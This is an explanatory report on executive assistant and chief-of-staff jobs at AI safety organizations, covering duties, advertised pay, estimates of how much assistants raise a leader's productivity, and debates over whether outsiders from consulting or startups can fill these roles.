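# Executive assistant and chief-of-staff roles at AI safety organizations

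## What do assistants and chiefs of staff do at AI safety organizations?

Assistants and chiefs of staff at AI safety organizations each support one person, or occasionally two or three, while most other non-research staff serve the whole organization. The person they support, called their principal, is usually a senior researcher, an executive or the head of a grantmaking team. Supporting a principal can range from booking a flight to making a decision while the principal is away. AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including human extinction. Most organizations in the field are small or medium-sized nonprofits, including research groups, think tanks, training programs and funders.

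80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and now focuses on AI, has written more about these jobs than most. So have users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways to do the most good. Coefficient Giving (2025), a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has backed AI safety work since 2015. Between November 2025 and July 2026, it advertised at least six chief-of-staff posts, most of them on AI.

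80,000 Hours' *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work* argues that some people are far more productive than average but still lose many hours to bureaucracy. An assistant who takes over tasks such as managing their inboxes and calendars raises the output of someone whose work matters a great deal, by what 80,000 Hours guesses is about 10%. 80,000 Hours recommends the path only "sometimes", to people with an especially good personal fit, and describes its own investigation as "shallow".

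Employers also have trouble finding chiefs of staff. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) cites two surveys of AI safety employers in which senior management and operations posts, including chief of staff, were the hardest to fill. 80,000 Hours ran one survey and a grantmaker ran the other. 80,000 Hours also hires for the assistant and chief-of-staff jobs it recommends.

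### Personal assistants, executive assistants and chiefs of staff

The most usable definitions of the assistant jobs come from Holly Morgan's October 2022 guide for Pineapple Operations, a project that kept a database of assistants looking for work in effective altruism. Morgan says a personal assistant (PA) tends to be a self-employed remote worker who spends perhaps five to ten hours a week on each client and saves them time in their private life, mostly through administration. An executive assistant tends to be a full-time, on-site employee who saves and manages the principal's working time through a mix of administration, motivation and general project help. Morgan calls both of them PAs in the rest of the guide.

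A chief of staff is a senior generalist in a non-research role that spans operations, management and projects. Chiefs of staff advise the leader they support, run projects for that person and can stand in for them. The role differs from an executive assistant's in degree. An executive assistant mostly protects the leader's time, while a chief of staff also makes some of the leader's decisions.

Research assistants help with the research itself, for instance by reading the literature or running analyses. Small employers sometimes combine this job with a personal assistant's, and Morgan quotes people on both sides of a combined "Research/Personal Assistant" arrangement. Operations staff support the whole organization. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 call for candidates, describes a 15-person operations team that runs HR, recruiting, finance, legal matters, the office, events,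 and technology and security systems. A chief operating officer leads this kind of work and builds the systems everyone relies on, rather than arranging a single principal's day.

### An assistant's tasks

Many of the tasks on Morgan's list protect the principal's attention. The assistant triages incoming email, politely declines requests, and schedules meetings, screening them more carefully than an app can. The assistant also writes a daily summary of what the priorities seem to be and briefs the principal before meetings and conferences. When the principal thinks of a task in the middle of other work, the assistant writes it down so the principal can get back to work. The assistant also tracks deadlines and calls companies that rarely answer the phone.

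Other tasks are closer to coaching. In a regular check-in, the assistant might ask which important tasks the principal worries won't get done that week, and what would make them more likely to get done. Some assistants check that the principal has started work or has spent an hour on the top priority. Morgan suggests that the assistant stand behind the principal "like a patient teacher" while the principal writes an email they have been dreading. Assistants also handle errands, such as arranging visas, getting keys copied, and searching for an apartment or a therapist.

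Employers' advertisements from 2026 match this list fairly well, but put more weight on writing and judgment. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank on the legal problems that AI raises, wanted an executive assistant who would protect its US director's focus time, even against requests from senior people. The assistant would also draft substantive letters good enough to send largely unchanged, and block out calendar time so that projects finish before they are due. The job included some PA work, in the form of occasional personal appointments and travel. LawAI also wanted someone keen to use AI systems to speed up the work.

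At MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, one assistant supports both the chief executive, who spends much of the time on fundraising, and the chief operating officer, who focuses on finance (*Executive Assistant (Berkeley)*, 2026). The assistant arranges travel between Berkeley and London, prepares board papers, takes minutes and reconciles expenses. The job can also depend on the principal's field. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, wanted an assistant who understood machine learning concepts and could work some evenings and weekends to fit the director's hours (*Technical Executive Assistant*, April 2025).

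### Two kinds of chief of staff

80,000 Hours distinguished two ways of doing the chief of staff's job in its 2026 review. Some chiefs of staff work across the principal's whole portfolio. They sit in on most meetings and decisions, manage the inbox, and help think through or carry out many projects at once. Others take over one part of the portfolio so that the principal can largely stop thinking about it. For example, they might manage certain employees, run a hiring round or lead the chief executive's communications. Either way, the chief of staff aims eventually to work with little supervision, which requires knowing how the principal would handle a given situation.

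The Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff* (2026) describes the portfolio-wide version of the role. The chief of staff runs the weekly executive meeting, controls the President's calendar and the information that reaches him, mediates disagreements between executives, and makes decisions on his behalf when necessary. The Center also wants systems that let it operate without the President for two weeks or more.

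GovAI, an AI policy think tank with offices in London and Washington, advertised for a *DC Chief of Staff* in summer 2026. The role is closer to the other version, in which the chief of staff is responsible for one part of the organization, here its work in Washington. The chief of staff would help find an office, run local hiring rounds, including the search for a head of US policy, and represent the executive director at meetings he cannot attend. GovAI wanted someone content to work behind the scenes without always receiving public credit.

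### One post in detail

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving was hiring a chief of staff for its technical AI safety team, which funds research aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The team had tripled in a year to six people, who were making about $150 million in grants annually. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* describes the role in unusual detail. The chief of staff supports the team's leader, Peter Favaloro, mainly by helping him expand the team quickly.

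Coefficient Giving described the same typical day for every post in that hiring round. It includes setting goals for both the chief of staff and the principal. The two spend one to three hours in meetings together, after which the chief of staff recommends what to delegate, track and follow up on. The chief of staff also has time for their own projects. The two work side by side, in person or remotely, and talk through difficult decisions as they come up.

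The example projects are a good deal larger than the daily routine suggests:

- Draft the team's growth strategy with Favaloro. The chief of staff collects feedback from colleagues, sets out the merits and drawbacks of different paths, and presents a plan to Coefficient Giving's leadership.
- Launch a new request for proposals, the public call through which a funder invites applications. That means setting the timetable, making sure the text will attract the right applicants, and coordinating the colleagues who write and publicize it.
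- Recruit senior technical staff. The chief of staff meets AI researchers outside the organization to learn what they want from a job, designs a role that would appeal to the best of them, and oversees the hiring.
- Manage the operations staff who track grants and handle communication with applicants and grantees.

Coefficient Giving wanted someone organized and discreet, with good judgment and a "service mindset". The person had to be able to complete a large, vaguely defined project with little oversight and speak for Favaloro in writing and in person. Broad familiarity with AI safety organizations and experience running and scaling a team counted in a candidate's favor. Technical expertise was a plus but not required, and Coefficient Giving told applicants that they need not meet every criterion.

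People in these roles may divide their time quite differently from what the job advertisement describes. 80,000 Hours warned that senior hires at small organizations may sometimes have to take on administrative tasks. Its own chief of staff, Jess Binksmith, had been doing administrative work that a new assistant was to take over, according to 80,000 Hours' *Executive Assistant to the CEO*, from August 2025.

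That assistant's job has a much narrower scope than the Coefficient Giving post. 80,000 Hours described much of the work as routine: the chief executive's calendar, inbox and daily planning, preparation for meetings, and the logistics of quarterly planning and the annual review. Its examples of recent one-off tasks included booking a restaurant, finding metrics for a speech and keeping a record of hiring decisions. The assistant would also help with projects such as staff retreats and senior hiring, with some room to propose ideas. This help would mostly involve scheduling, gathering staff opinions and drafting messages, whereas the chief of staff at Coefficient Giving would run the hiring round.

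By May 2026 80,000 Hours was looking for another executive assistant, this time part-time, on a contract of 10 to 25 hours a week. *Open contracting position* describes the job as assisting Aric Floyd, who presents and writes scripts for the organization's YouTube channel about AI. Each day the assistant would read the team's messages, Floyd's calendar and any requests from his manager, and turn them into a time-blocked schedule with reasons for the order. The assistant would also draft messages in Floyd's voice for him to edit and send, and tell colleagues what he had and had not finished. Floyd is an associate video producer, so an executive assistant's principal need not be an executive. Floyd's employer, like Favaloro's, regards his time as a bottleneck, and both employers called the person they hoped to hire a "force multiplier".

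### How far titles can be trusted

80,000 Hours advertised a second role supporting Floyd in the same month. *Open position* (2026) describes a full-time "Operational Partner" who would combine the work of a writing partner, a project manager and an executive assistant. On some days the partner would rewrite a section of a script, and on others they would ask Floyd, "Are you avoiding any part of the writing?" 80,000 Hours noted that it would probably not need the part-time assistant if it filled this post.

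MATS's *Executive Business Partner (London)* (2026) describes a job handling scheduling, travel, expenses and commitment tracking for three senior leaders, which would ordinarily be called executive assistant work. At FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, an *Executive Operations Assistant* manages communications, calendars and travel for the chief executive and president. Some organizations still use the plainer title of personal assistant, and the July *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) lists one at Principles of Intelligence, another AI safety nonprofit.

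The meaning of "chief of staff" varies just as much, so a candidate learns more from the list of duties than from the title. The work in the Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff (Public Engagement)* (2026) covers an editorial calendar, performance dashboards, review workflows and outside contractors, which is closer to program management than to standing in for a leader. Conversely, Coefficient Giving advertised a post in 2025 with a grantmaker's title, associate program officer, but the job was largely to support one senior colleague, Alex Lawsen, with daily priorities and correspondence.

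### Pay

Advertised pay varies widely. The 2026 figure for AI governance in the table below comes from Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* hiring round, which closed in May 2026. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks.

| Post | Source | Date | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time assistants, average of five advertisements | Morgan | Early 2022 | £50,600 |
| Technical executive assistant | Center for AI Safety | April 2025 | $80,000–110,000 |
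| Executive assistant to the CEO, London | 80,000 Hours | August 2025 | £41,000–75,000 |
| Chiefs of staff, three posts | Coefficient Giving | November 2025 | $172,389–204,060 |
| Chief of staff, public engagement | Center for AI Safety | February 2026 | $140,000–190,000 |
| Chief of staff to the President | Center for AI Safety | May 2026 | $220,000–345,000 |
| Chief of staff, AI governance | Coefficient Giving | May 2026 | $231,000–280,000 |
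| Chief of staff, operations team, London | 80,000 Hours | May 2026 | £93,000–121,000 |
| Executive assistant, part-time contract | 80,000 Hours | May 2026 | $40–80 an hour |
| Operational partner | 80,000 Hours | May 2026 | $125,000–145,000 |
| Executive business partner, London | MATS | July 2026 | £55,000–80,000 |
| Chief of staff, Washington | GovAI | August 2026 | $148,000–205,000 |
| Executive assistant | LawAI | September 2026 | $70,000–100,000 |
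| Executive assistant, Berkeley | MATS | September 2026 | $91,500–122,000 |

The difference between the £50,600 figure from early 2022 and the $345,000 figure from 2026 mostly reflects seniority, city and currency. The five advertisements behind Morgan's average were all for full-time assistants, so by the guide's definitions they were probably closer to executive assistant jobs than to PA jobs. Their starting salaries ranged from £30,000 to £77,000. Part-time PAs, whose clients mostly paid out of their own pockets, commonly earned £20 to £40 an hour.

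Pay comparisons within one employer are more reliable. The Center for AI Safety offered its President's chief of staff about three times what it had offered a technical executive assistant a year earlier, although the job board labeled the assistant's post part-time. At 80,000 Hours in London, the bottom of the chief of staff range is £18,000 above the top of the executive assistant range. Operations jobs overlap with both. Arden Koehler's May 2026 announcement of vacancies at 80,000 Hours listed $90,000 to $143,000 for associates and specialists in recruiting, business operations and people operations.

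It is less clear whether pay is rising. Coefficient Giving's 2026 offer for AI governance is higher than any in its 2025 round, but its biosecurity chief of staff could start at $167,325, less than any of the 2025 posts. These advertisements are limited evidence because they come from a handful of employers that publish their ranges, and the opening offers may differ from what the person hired ends up earning. The figures also include different things. Coefficient Giving's 2025 totals include a retirement grant of around $23,000, whereas GovAI pays its 10% retirement contribution on top of the salary.

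## How much does a good assistant add to a leader's output?

According to the multiplier argument, an assistant who raises a very productive person's output by some percentage has roughly that percentage of the person's impact. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates that an assistant who takes over administrative work and makes the principal 10% more productive has a tenth of the principal's impact. University researchers may save especially many hours this way.

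A 10% rise in a leader's output raises their impact by 10% only if impact grows in proportion to output. The assistant can claim credit for the whole gain only if the leader would otherwise have had no assistant.

80,000 Hours also doesn't explain how it arrived at the 10% or say how many hours leaders spend on administration. It applies the figure to a "good" executive assistant in one place and a "highly talented" one in another. Its 2026 review, which covers chiefs of staff, draws on a more thorough investigation and recommends the work outright to people who suit it. The review calls the opportunity cost of leadership time "enormous" but doesn't estimate the percentage a chief of staff adds. It relies instead on interviews, including one with a chief of staff who had led a hiring round and drafted public communications, freeing the chief executive for more urgent strategic questions.

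### Estimates from assistants and employers

Tanya Singh was executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that has since closed. She very roughly estimated that she saved him an hour a day. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed her in 2018, described this as "buying" more Bostrom, which donors could not otherwise do because his salary was already covered. Singh also helped manage the institute and reportedly saved other staff more than an hour for each hour she worked.

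Matthew van der Merwe was a research assistant and project manager for another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, while Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Van der Merwe very roughly estimated that his work added 5–25% to the book's impact and freed 10–33% of Ord's time. Ord had already committed to the book, so van der Merwe contributed mostly by improving the text, keeping it on schedule and promoting it. He had taken the job after a calculation much like 80,000 Hours'. He thought adding about 10% to the impact of such a book was better than spending two years on independent projects, because a project that valuable would have taken him much longer than two years to find and finish.

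Another assistant reported saving a researcher about 10 hours in some weeks, and making possible projects worth more than $50,000.

Morgan gives the widest range, estimating that a well-matched full-time assistant generally raises the principal's productivity by 10–100%. Morgan had assisted several people in effective altruism and ran a service that helped assistants find work. One person with an executive assistant gave the same range, putting the pair's value at 110–200% of that person's value alone. That person was replying to Morgan's estimate, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

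Reported gains from part-time remote assistants are smaller. *Advice on how to get a remote personal/executive assistant*, a guide by someone who used three of them, estimates the saving at 20–30 hours a month, or roughly five to seven hours a week. A failed trial would cost about £300 and take about 12 hours of the principal's time. A commenter from a university group reported that a remote assistant worked about 20 hours a month but saved the group only about 10, because explaining the tasks took time and the assistant was slower at them. Singh's ratio of hours saved to hours worked was at least twice as high.

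All these people were estimating the value of their own work or of an assistant they had chosen to hire. None reported logging the principal's hours before and after the assistant arrived, or comparing the principal with a similar one who had no assistant. People whose arrangement failed are also less likely to write about it. The estimates make it plausible that a good assistant saves the principal five to ten hours a week, but they are weak evidence about what the principal achieves with those hours.

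80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations* reports a 2017 survey in which leaders of effective altruism organizations estimated what recent hires were worth to them over three years, given that they could have hired someone else. The median was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one, but the hires included researchers and others as well as operations staff. Kyle Scott, who managed operations staff at a nonprofit in Berkeley, separately put a good junior operations hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. 80,000 Hours warns that such figures are "highly approximate", and neither set is specific to assistants.

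### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented but close to assistants' estimates. A principal does 35 hours of core work a week, meaning the research, writing or decision-making that only they can do. An assistant frees seven hours and takes two hours to manage, so core work rises by five hours.

| Assumption | Calculation | Gain in the principal's output |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hours are as valuable as the rest | 5 ÷ 35 | 14% |
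| Extra hours are worth half as much | 2.5 ÷ 35 | 7% |
| Full value, but no net benefit in the first 4 months of an 18-month stay | 14.3% × 14 ÷ 18 | 11% |
| Half value and the same slow start | 7.1% × 14 ÷ 18 | 6% |

The four-month onboarding estimate, which came from a combined research and personal assistant, is at the pessimistic end of what people told Morgan. An employer with the same kind of assistant said a few weeks, another employer said a couple of weeks, and a third said the assistant freed up time right away. How long the assistant stays matters at least as much. An assistant who takes four months to become useful and leaves after six adds less than 5% to the leader's output over the whole period, even if the extra hours are as valuable as the leader's other hours. Morgan therefore urges assistants to tell the principal honestly how long they expect to stay.

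The assistant's counterfactual impact is probably smaller than 11%, because the principal would likely have hired someone else. Suppose the next-best candidate would have produced a net gain of three hours a week instead of five, after the same slow start. The better candidate then adds two hours a week, or about 4% of the principal's output over the 18 months. If the post would have stayed empty, the counterfactual impact is the full 11%.

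Given that 4%, taking the job is the better choice only if the principal's work is worth more than about 22 times what the assistant would have achieved elsewhere. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the threshold is nine times. People who believe that a few researchers matter vastly more than everyone else may find even the higher threshold easy to meet, but that belief is a much stronger claim than saying the principal is very good.

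80,000 Hours points out that taking a job frees the runner-up to do something useful elsewhere, so subtracting the runner-up's whole contribution undercounts the benefit. The assistant's salary reduces the net benefit, however, because the employer could have spent that money on something else.

### Dependence on the principal

According to the multiplier argument, an assistant's impact depends heavily on the principal's. If the principal's research leads nowhere, 14% more of it is worth nothing, and if the research does harm, the assistant adds to the harm. Choosing the right principal can therefore matter more than being an excellent assistant. For example, adding 5% to one person's work is worth more than adding 14% to another's if the first person's work is three times as valuable.

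It is hard to tell in advance which leaders' work will be valuable. 80,000 Hours notes that AI safety organizations often work on neglected problems with few feedback loops, so a principal may spend years on a strategy before anyone learns whether it was good. Assistants may also overrate the people they chose to work for. 80,000 Hours described Bostrom as one of Singh's intellectual heroes. Such admiration probably helps an assistant stay motivated, but it isn't independent evidence that the principal's work is valuable.

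### What the extra hours are worth

The person who gave the 110–200% estimate guessed that increasing returns were more common than diminishing returns in their kind of work. The most popular books have far more readers than slightly worse ones, so a little extra effort on a book might attract disproportionately more readers. Diminishing returns seem the more natural assumption, because a principal who plans well already does the most important work first, so the hours an assistant frees go to less important work. The person who gave the estimate also acknowledged that some opportunities run out, since only so many podcasts have a large audience.

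How much an assistant adds by freeing a leader's time depends on the returns to extra hours of work. Suppose the value of a leader's work is proportional to *h*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *h* is weekly hours of core work and *a* measures those returns. If an assistant lets the leader go from 35 to 40 hours of core work, the value is multiplied by (40/35)<sup>*a*</sup>. The gain is 7% if *a* is 0.5, 14% if *a* is 1, and 31% if *a* is 2.

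However, returns that increase for the principal may not increase for the world. If an assistant helps a principal win a prestigious post or a place on a popular podcast, someone else probably loses it. The world gains only the difference between what the two people would have done with the opportunity. This is less of a problem when an assistant helps a principal finish safety research sooner, unless another group was about to publish the same result.

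Saved time alone can't account for the highest estimates. Suppose the principal in the example also has 15 hours of administration a week. An assistant who took over all of it and needed no management would raise core work by 43%. A gain of 100% would have to come mostly from the principal working better, or from projects that would not otherwise have happened.

Several people think most of the value comes from benefits other than saved time. Tara Mac Aulay, who had run operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected to treating operations work mainly as a way of freeing other people's time. 80,000 Hours quoted her as saying that a good operations person also finds bottlenecks and solves problems so that the organization can do "qualitatively different work". The person who gave the 110–200% estimate also considered saved time a small part of the benefit. Knowing that someone would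 catch any important email reduced their stress and risk of burnout, and let them concentrate without checking messages every hour. The assistant also made it easier to turn down requests, and could bring skills that the principal lacked.

Benefits like these take time to develop. In *Force Multiplication*, a talk about support roles, Singh (2018) said an assistant starts by doing what Bostrom called "not making a mess of things". The assistant then learns to predict the principal's preferences well enough that the principal delegates more, and later develops complementary skills, such as knowing how to market a book if the principal is writing one. Other people accept the assistant as a stand-in for the principal's judgment only after a long association, and Singh thought this stage freed the most attention. If she is right, the onboarding estimates describe when an assistant becomes a net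 benefit, which could be long before the assistant is most useful. An assistant who leaves after a year may never reach that later stage.

### Leaders who manage without an assistant

The person who gave the 110–200% estimate also said that some of the highest performers they knew had no executive assistant. They guessed that extremely productive people benefit less, perhaps because they already handle email and priorities well. The multiplier argument favors assisting the most productive people because it assumes a fixed percentage gain. If the percentage shrinks as productivity rises, that argument is weaker, and the best principal to assist may be someone who is very good but badly organized.

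Singh took the opposite view. She told her audience that highly impactful people always have others supporting them behind the scenes, and mentioned Scott's list of people who had no assistant or project manager but arguably should have. Neither observation settles the matter, because some leaders without assistants may not need one, and others may never have tried working with one or may have tried and delegated badly.

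Poor delegation seems to be common. *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*, which collects the views of a dozen operations staff, lists it as one of four major themes, although the sample leaned toward organizations that build the effective altruism community. A principal also needs administrative work to hand over. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, spent more than 95% of their working time on research because its operations team handled so much else. In a 40-hour week, that leaves less than two hours for a personal assistant to save. Senior managers may benefit more, since they can spend most of their time in meetings, and an assistant could decline, shorten or attend some of these for them.

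### Assistants from outside the community

The next-best candidate in the worked example might be a professional assistant with no connection to AI safety or effective altruism. If that person would do the job equally well, someone who takes it to reduce AI risk adds little.

80,000 Hours argues that hiring operations staff from outside effective altruism usually doesn't work out. Staff need to know an organization's values to make even small decisions, such as how much to spend on accountants, and an executive assistant saves more time if they understand the principal's work. Colleagues may also expect new staff to communicate in unusual ways, such as giving rough numerical estimates with confidence intervals. 80,000 Hours has found that people less interested in effective altruism are much more likely to leave. These claims rest largely on the 2017 survey and on input from 12 people who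 had worked in operations, mostly at organizations close to the movement. The 12 disagreed about how much fit with effective altruism matters, and 80,000 Hours says some of its information may be out of date.

Morgan is less certain that insiders are the better choice. Many people in effective altruism want assistant work only for the short or medium term, as a step toward a more senior role. This seems to contradict the claim that outsiders leave sooner. But an insider's departure can be less of a loss, because they may take what they have learned to another useful job, sometimes with the same employer. In either case, a principal who has just spent months training an assistant has to start again.

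The answer probably depends on the tasks. 80,000 Hours accepts that outsiders are easier to hire for work with clear steps, and that cultural fit matters less in remote and temporary positions. Much PA work fits that description. The remote assistants in *Advice on how to get a remote personal/executive assistant* came from commercial agencies and booked venues, arranged travel and paid invoices. It is harder to write instructions for deciding which of two urgent requests a leader should refuse, and familiarity with the field should matter more for that kind of work.

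A principal can try an agency assistant cheaply. One British agency charged a minimum of £270 for 10 hours and let clients switch assistants. However, a commenter who tried several American services found that one charging $50 an hour did better work than one charging $30. Trying a good agency first gives a principal better grounds for thinking that only an insider will do.

### AI agents and assistant work

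The percentage estimates date from about 2022 or earlier. 80,000 Hours released an audio version of its executive assistant review in October 2021, so the 10% figure is at least that old. 80,000 Hours notes in its 2026 review that since 2023, AI models have gone from simple chatbots to autonomous agents capable of expert-level software engineering. Much of an assistant's traditional work, such as sorting email, arranging meetings and preparing briefings, looks easier than that.

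The relevant comparison is therefore now with a principal who has an AI agent, not one who does everything alone. Suppose an agent would free four of the seven hours in the worked example. The human assistant then frees only the other three and still takes two hours to manage, so the net gain falls from five hours to one, or about 3% of the principal's core work.

That calculation assumes the assistant keeps doing the same job. An assistant who runs the agents could take on more of the principal's work, and would have more time for tasks that depend on trust or physical presence, such as telling a senior colleague to wait or sitting with the principal while they write something they have been avoiding. In September 2026, employers were still advertising for people to manage calendars and inboxes, and LawAI wanted an assistant keen to use AI. These advertisements suggest that agents had not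 made the job redundant, but they don't show how many hours a human assistant still saves. The older estimates don't either, because none of them separates the work software could now do from the work that still needs a person.

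## Do chief-of-staff roles suit experienced generalists from consulting or startups?

80,000 Hours writes in its 2026 review that people with strategy and management experience "might be a great fit" for senior operations posts, including chief of staff, if they also have deep knowledge of AI safety and the motivation to work on it. The experience could come from a fast-growing startup or nonprofit, or from consulting, finance, tech or recruiting. 80,000 Hours warns that even people with impressive CVs will probably have to learn about the field before anyone hires them.

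A top candidate might have led operations while an organization grew from a handful of staff to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. Most AI safety organizations are fairly small, so experience working in a small team or running one's own program inside a larger company also helps. One expert told 80,000 Hours that a chief operating officer's job often resembles strategy consulting, because both involve working out how an organization runs and how to improve it. But the chief operating officer also carries out the changes, which a consultant may never have done.

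This advice is for people who already have the experience, and it doesn't mean that someone worried about AI should go into consulting to get it. In a 2017 entry in *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours regretted that its career guide had steered some readers toward consulting and tech entrepreneurship, which it thought were rarely the best early-career options for people focused on its top problems.

80,000 Hours is less clear about how much AI safety knowledge is enough. It asks for "deep" knowledge in its summary but later says that "some" is critical. It also encourages experienced people to apply for jobs right away and learn as they go.

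### Why employers want AI safety knowledge

Senior staff sometimes make decisions in a leader's place, so they need to understand the reasons behind the organization's choices. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a team that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years. Such a team will probably spend money and set priorities differently from an ordinary nonprofit. A newcomer who doesn't understand why might run an efficient fundraising campaign that appeals to the wrong donors, or set a budget that is far too cautious. This understanding is especially important for a chief of staff, who may have to act for the leader at short notice.

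80,000 Hours also argues that people who believe in the mission do better work and enjoy the culture more, and that busy teams are reluctant to spend time training someone. These are weaker reasons to insist on prior knowledge. Someone can believe in the mission before they have context, meaning a working knowledge of the field's arguments, organizations and people. Employers can also choose to make time for training, and some already do by running reading groups, sending new staff to conferences and assigning them mentors.

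How much context a chief of staff needs also depends on the employer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, whereas the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, covers many areas and has less of a house view.

### Evidence of a shortage

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people running AI safety organizations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists great chiefs of staff among the people employers find hardest to hire, along with people who have policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. Barnes didn't report how many respondents named each group. The other survey that 80,000 Hours cites is harder to assess because 80,000 Hours doesn't name the grantmaker that ran it or give any figures.

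In April 2026, the organizers of a new training program for generalists said that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements were strong alignment with the mission, meaningful context and general competence. The organizers based these figures on their own experience and on anecdotes about employers they didn't name, although they had also spoken to about 30 senior leaders over six months.

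The organizers had an interest in showing that the field needed their program. The number is also low partly because they took "meaningful context" to mean more than an introductory course provides, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants could have done the job after some training.

Other employers describe a stronger pool. One hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates per round looked immediately qualified to advance, although passing an early screen is easier than meeting every requirement. Another organization received 670 applications for one special projects post. A large number of applications is weak evidence of quality, since AI has made them easy to produce. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés.

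*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of about three years of writing on hiring, also concluded that chiefs of staff and heads of operations were scarce. Employers usually want someone both experienced and aligned with the mission, but they mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". The author had been around the field for only four months, relied partly on unpublished data, and warned that much of the material came from a few people and organizations. The sources reporting a shortage therefore provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

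### An earlier shortage that eased

80,000 Hours has made a similar claim before. Todd and Duda (2018) argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* that operations jobs were among the highest-impact roles in the movement. Todd also helped run the 2025 survey.

The 2017 survey described in 80,000 Hours' *Operations management* only moderately supports this claim. When leaders named their own organizations' greatest needs, they mentioned operations 10 times, as often as administrators, assistants and office managers combined. They mentioned management 15 times and generalist researchers 20 times.

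80,000 Hours later said it should have been more skeptical of its talent survey results, especially the values leaders placed on recent hires. It had given too little thought to how much senior staff time hiring and managing new people might take. It didn't think this changed its core advice. But in 2020 it added a note to the 2018 article saying that operations jobs had become easier to fill, including with people from outside the community, and that there were fewer vacancies and more competition for them.

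By early 2022, several people in effective altruism thought the shortage had returned. One, who had worked in operations at an academic AI safety center, rated the need for personal assistants and chiefs of staff at 9 out of 10, compared with 7 for chief operating officers. Someone else, who had hired operations staff for fully remote organizations, had never noticed a shortage. Their vacancies regularly drew more than 100 applicants, about 10 of them highly skilled, and they suspected that the employers who struggled to hire were mostly those that required staff to live in expensive cities.

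The market seems to have changed at least twice in four years, so the 2025 and 2026 surveys may soon be out of date, particularly for someone who would need a year or two to prepare for a chief-of-staff job.

### How long it takes to learn the field

People who hire for these jobs disagree about whether an experienced outsider needs weeks or months to learn enough about AI safety. One of the training program's organizers, speaking personally, argued that a program manager at a small organization makes strategic judgment calls almost every week, and that people without a good understanding of AI safety tend to get these wrong. In the organizer's view, training an outsider is expensive and risky because learning enough for core work can take months, and often the person never does.

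A manager at a think tank that covers dozens of policy issues disagreed. They thought that a really good people and program manager could learn a new field well enough in two or three weeks, and that management skills were much harder to teach.

Two people trying to move into AI safety interviewed employers in the field in 2026. Several employers thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field to work in it within weeks, whereas professional judgment and outside relationships took years to develop. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. That person learned enough in weeks and made the organization much more efficient.

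This evidence is thin. The interviewers contacted about 20 organizations, completed seven interviews, including a follow-up with someone they had already interviewed, and received one written response. They spoke mostly to organizations working on governance or field-building rather than technical research. They called their findings "directional" and acknowledged that their own job searches made them more likely to see a problem. The employers also disagreed about research managers, and some argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without research-related context.

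Someone who used to run a regional AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. People in the field have very different worldviews, and it is easy to reduce these to a few bullet points and think one understands them, a mistake this person admitted to making.

Sources also disagree about how much preparation is enough. Barnes reported that several employers would consider a fellowship or a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches newcomers about AI safety, enough context for jobs outside technical research. The applicant would also need to be talented or have one to three years' experience in a relevant skill. But the training program's organizers said the non-research jobs they had in mind required more than a BlueDot course. Both could be right if the jobs differ. A course might prepare someone to follow a meeting about AI policy, but not to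 predict which of two projects a principal would cut.

An insider also has to learn some of this on the job. A new chief of staff who knows the field still has to learn how a particular principal makes decisions, so the insider's head start covers only part of the job.

Hiring a capable outsider who needs months of training can be better than waiting for a fully prepared candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outsider is available now but needs three months of training, while the prepared candidate would take eight months to find. Over the next 18 months, the outsider would provide 15 useful months and the prepared candidate 10, so the prepared candidate would have to be 1.5 times as valuable per month to justify the wait. However, if one in three outsiders never learns enough, the outsider's expected contribution also falls to 10 months, before counting the time the principal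 spends on failed training. The choice depends heavily on that failure rate, which none of these accounts measures.

### Hard ops and soft ops

Some people in the field divide operations work into "hard ops", such as finance and law, and "soft ops", such as managing programs and finding or developing staff. Hard ops depends mainly on professional expertise, so employers can usually hire from outside the field. Soft ops, which makes up most of a chief of staff's work, depends more on context.

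Outsiders can struggle even with hard ops, such as accounting, if nobody has told them what the organization needs. Tara Mac Aulay, a former leader of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave an example in *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The Centre once gave much of its financial work to a prominent professional services company. Mac Aulay called the result "horrendous", because the company was used to other kinds of small business and didn't know which figures mattered to the Centre. The Centre later outsourced much of its bookkeeping, but only after its own staff had learned enough accounting to help design the system.

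80,000 Hours billed the interview as covering what it had got wrong about operations. Mac Aulay objected mainly to how it had described the work. She didn't dispute the shortage, and she agreed that organizations should hire people committed to the community. She said operations staff needed "a huge amount of context" to set priorities well, and complained that outsiders worried too much about professionalism and full legal compliance. But an experienced outsider's caution could be valuable if insiders are underestimating a legal risk.

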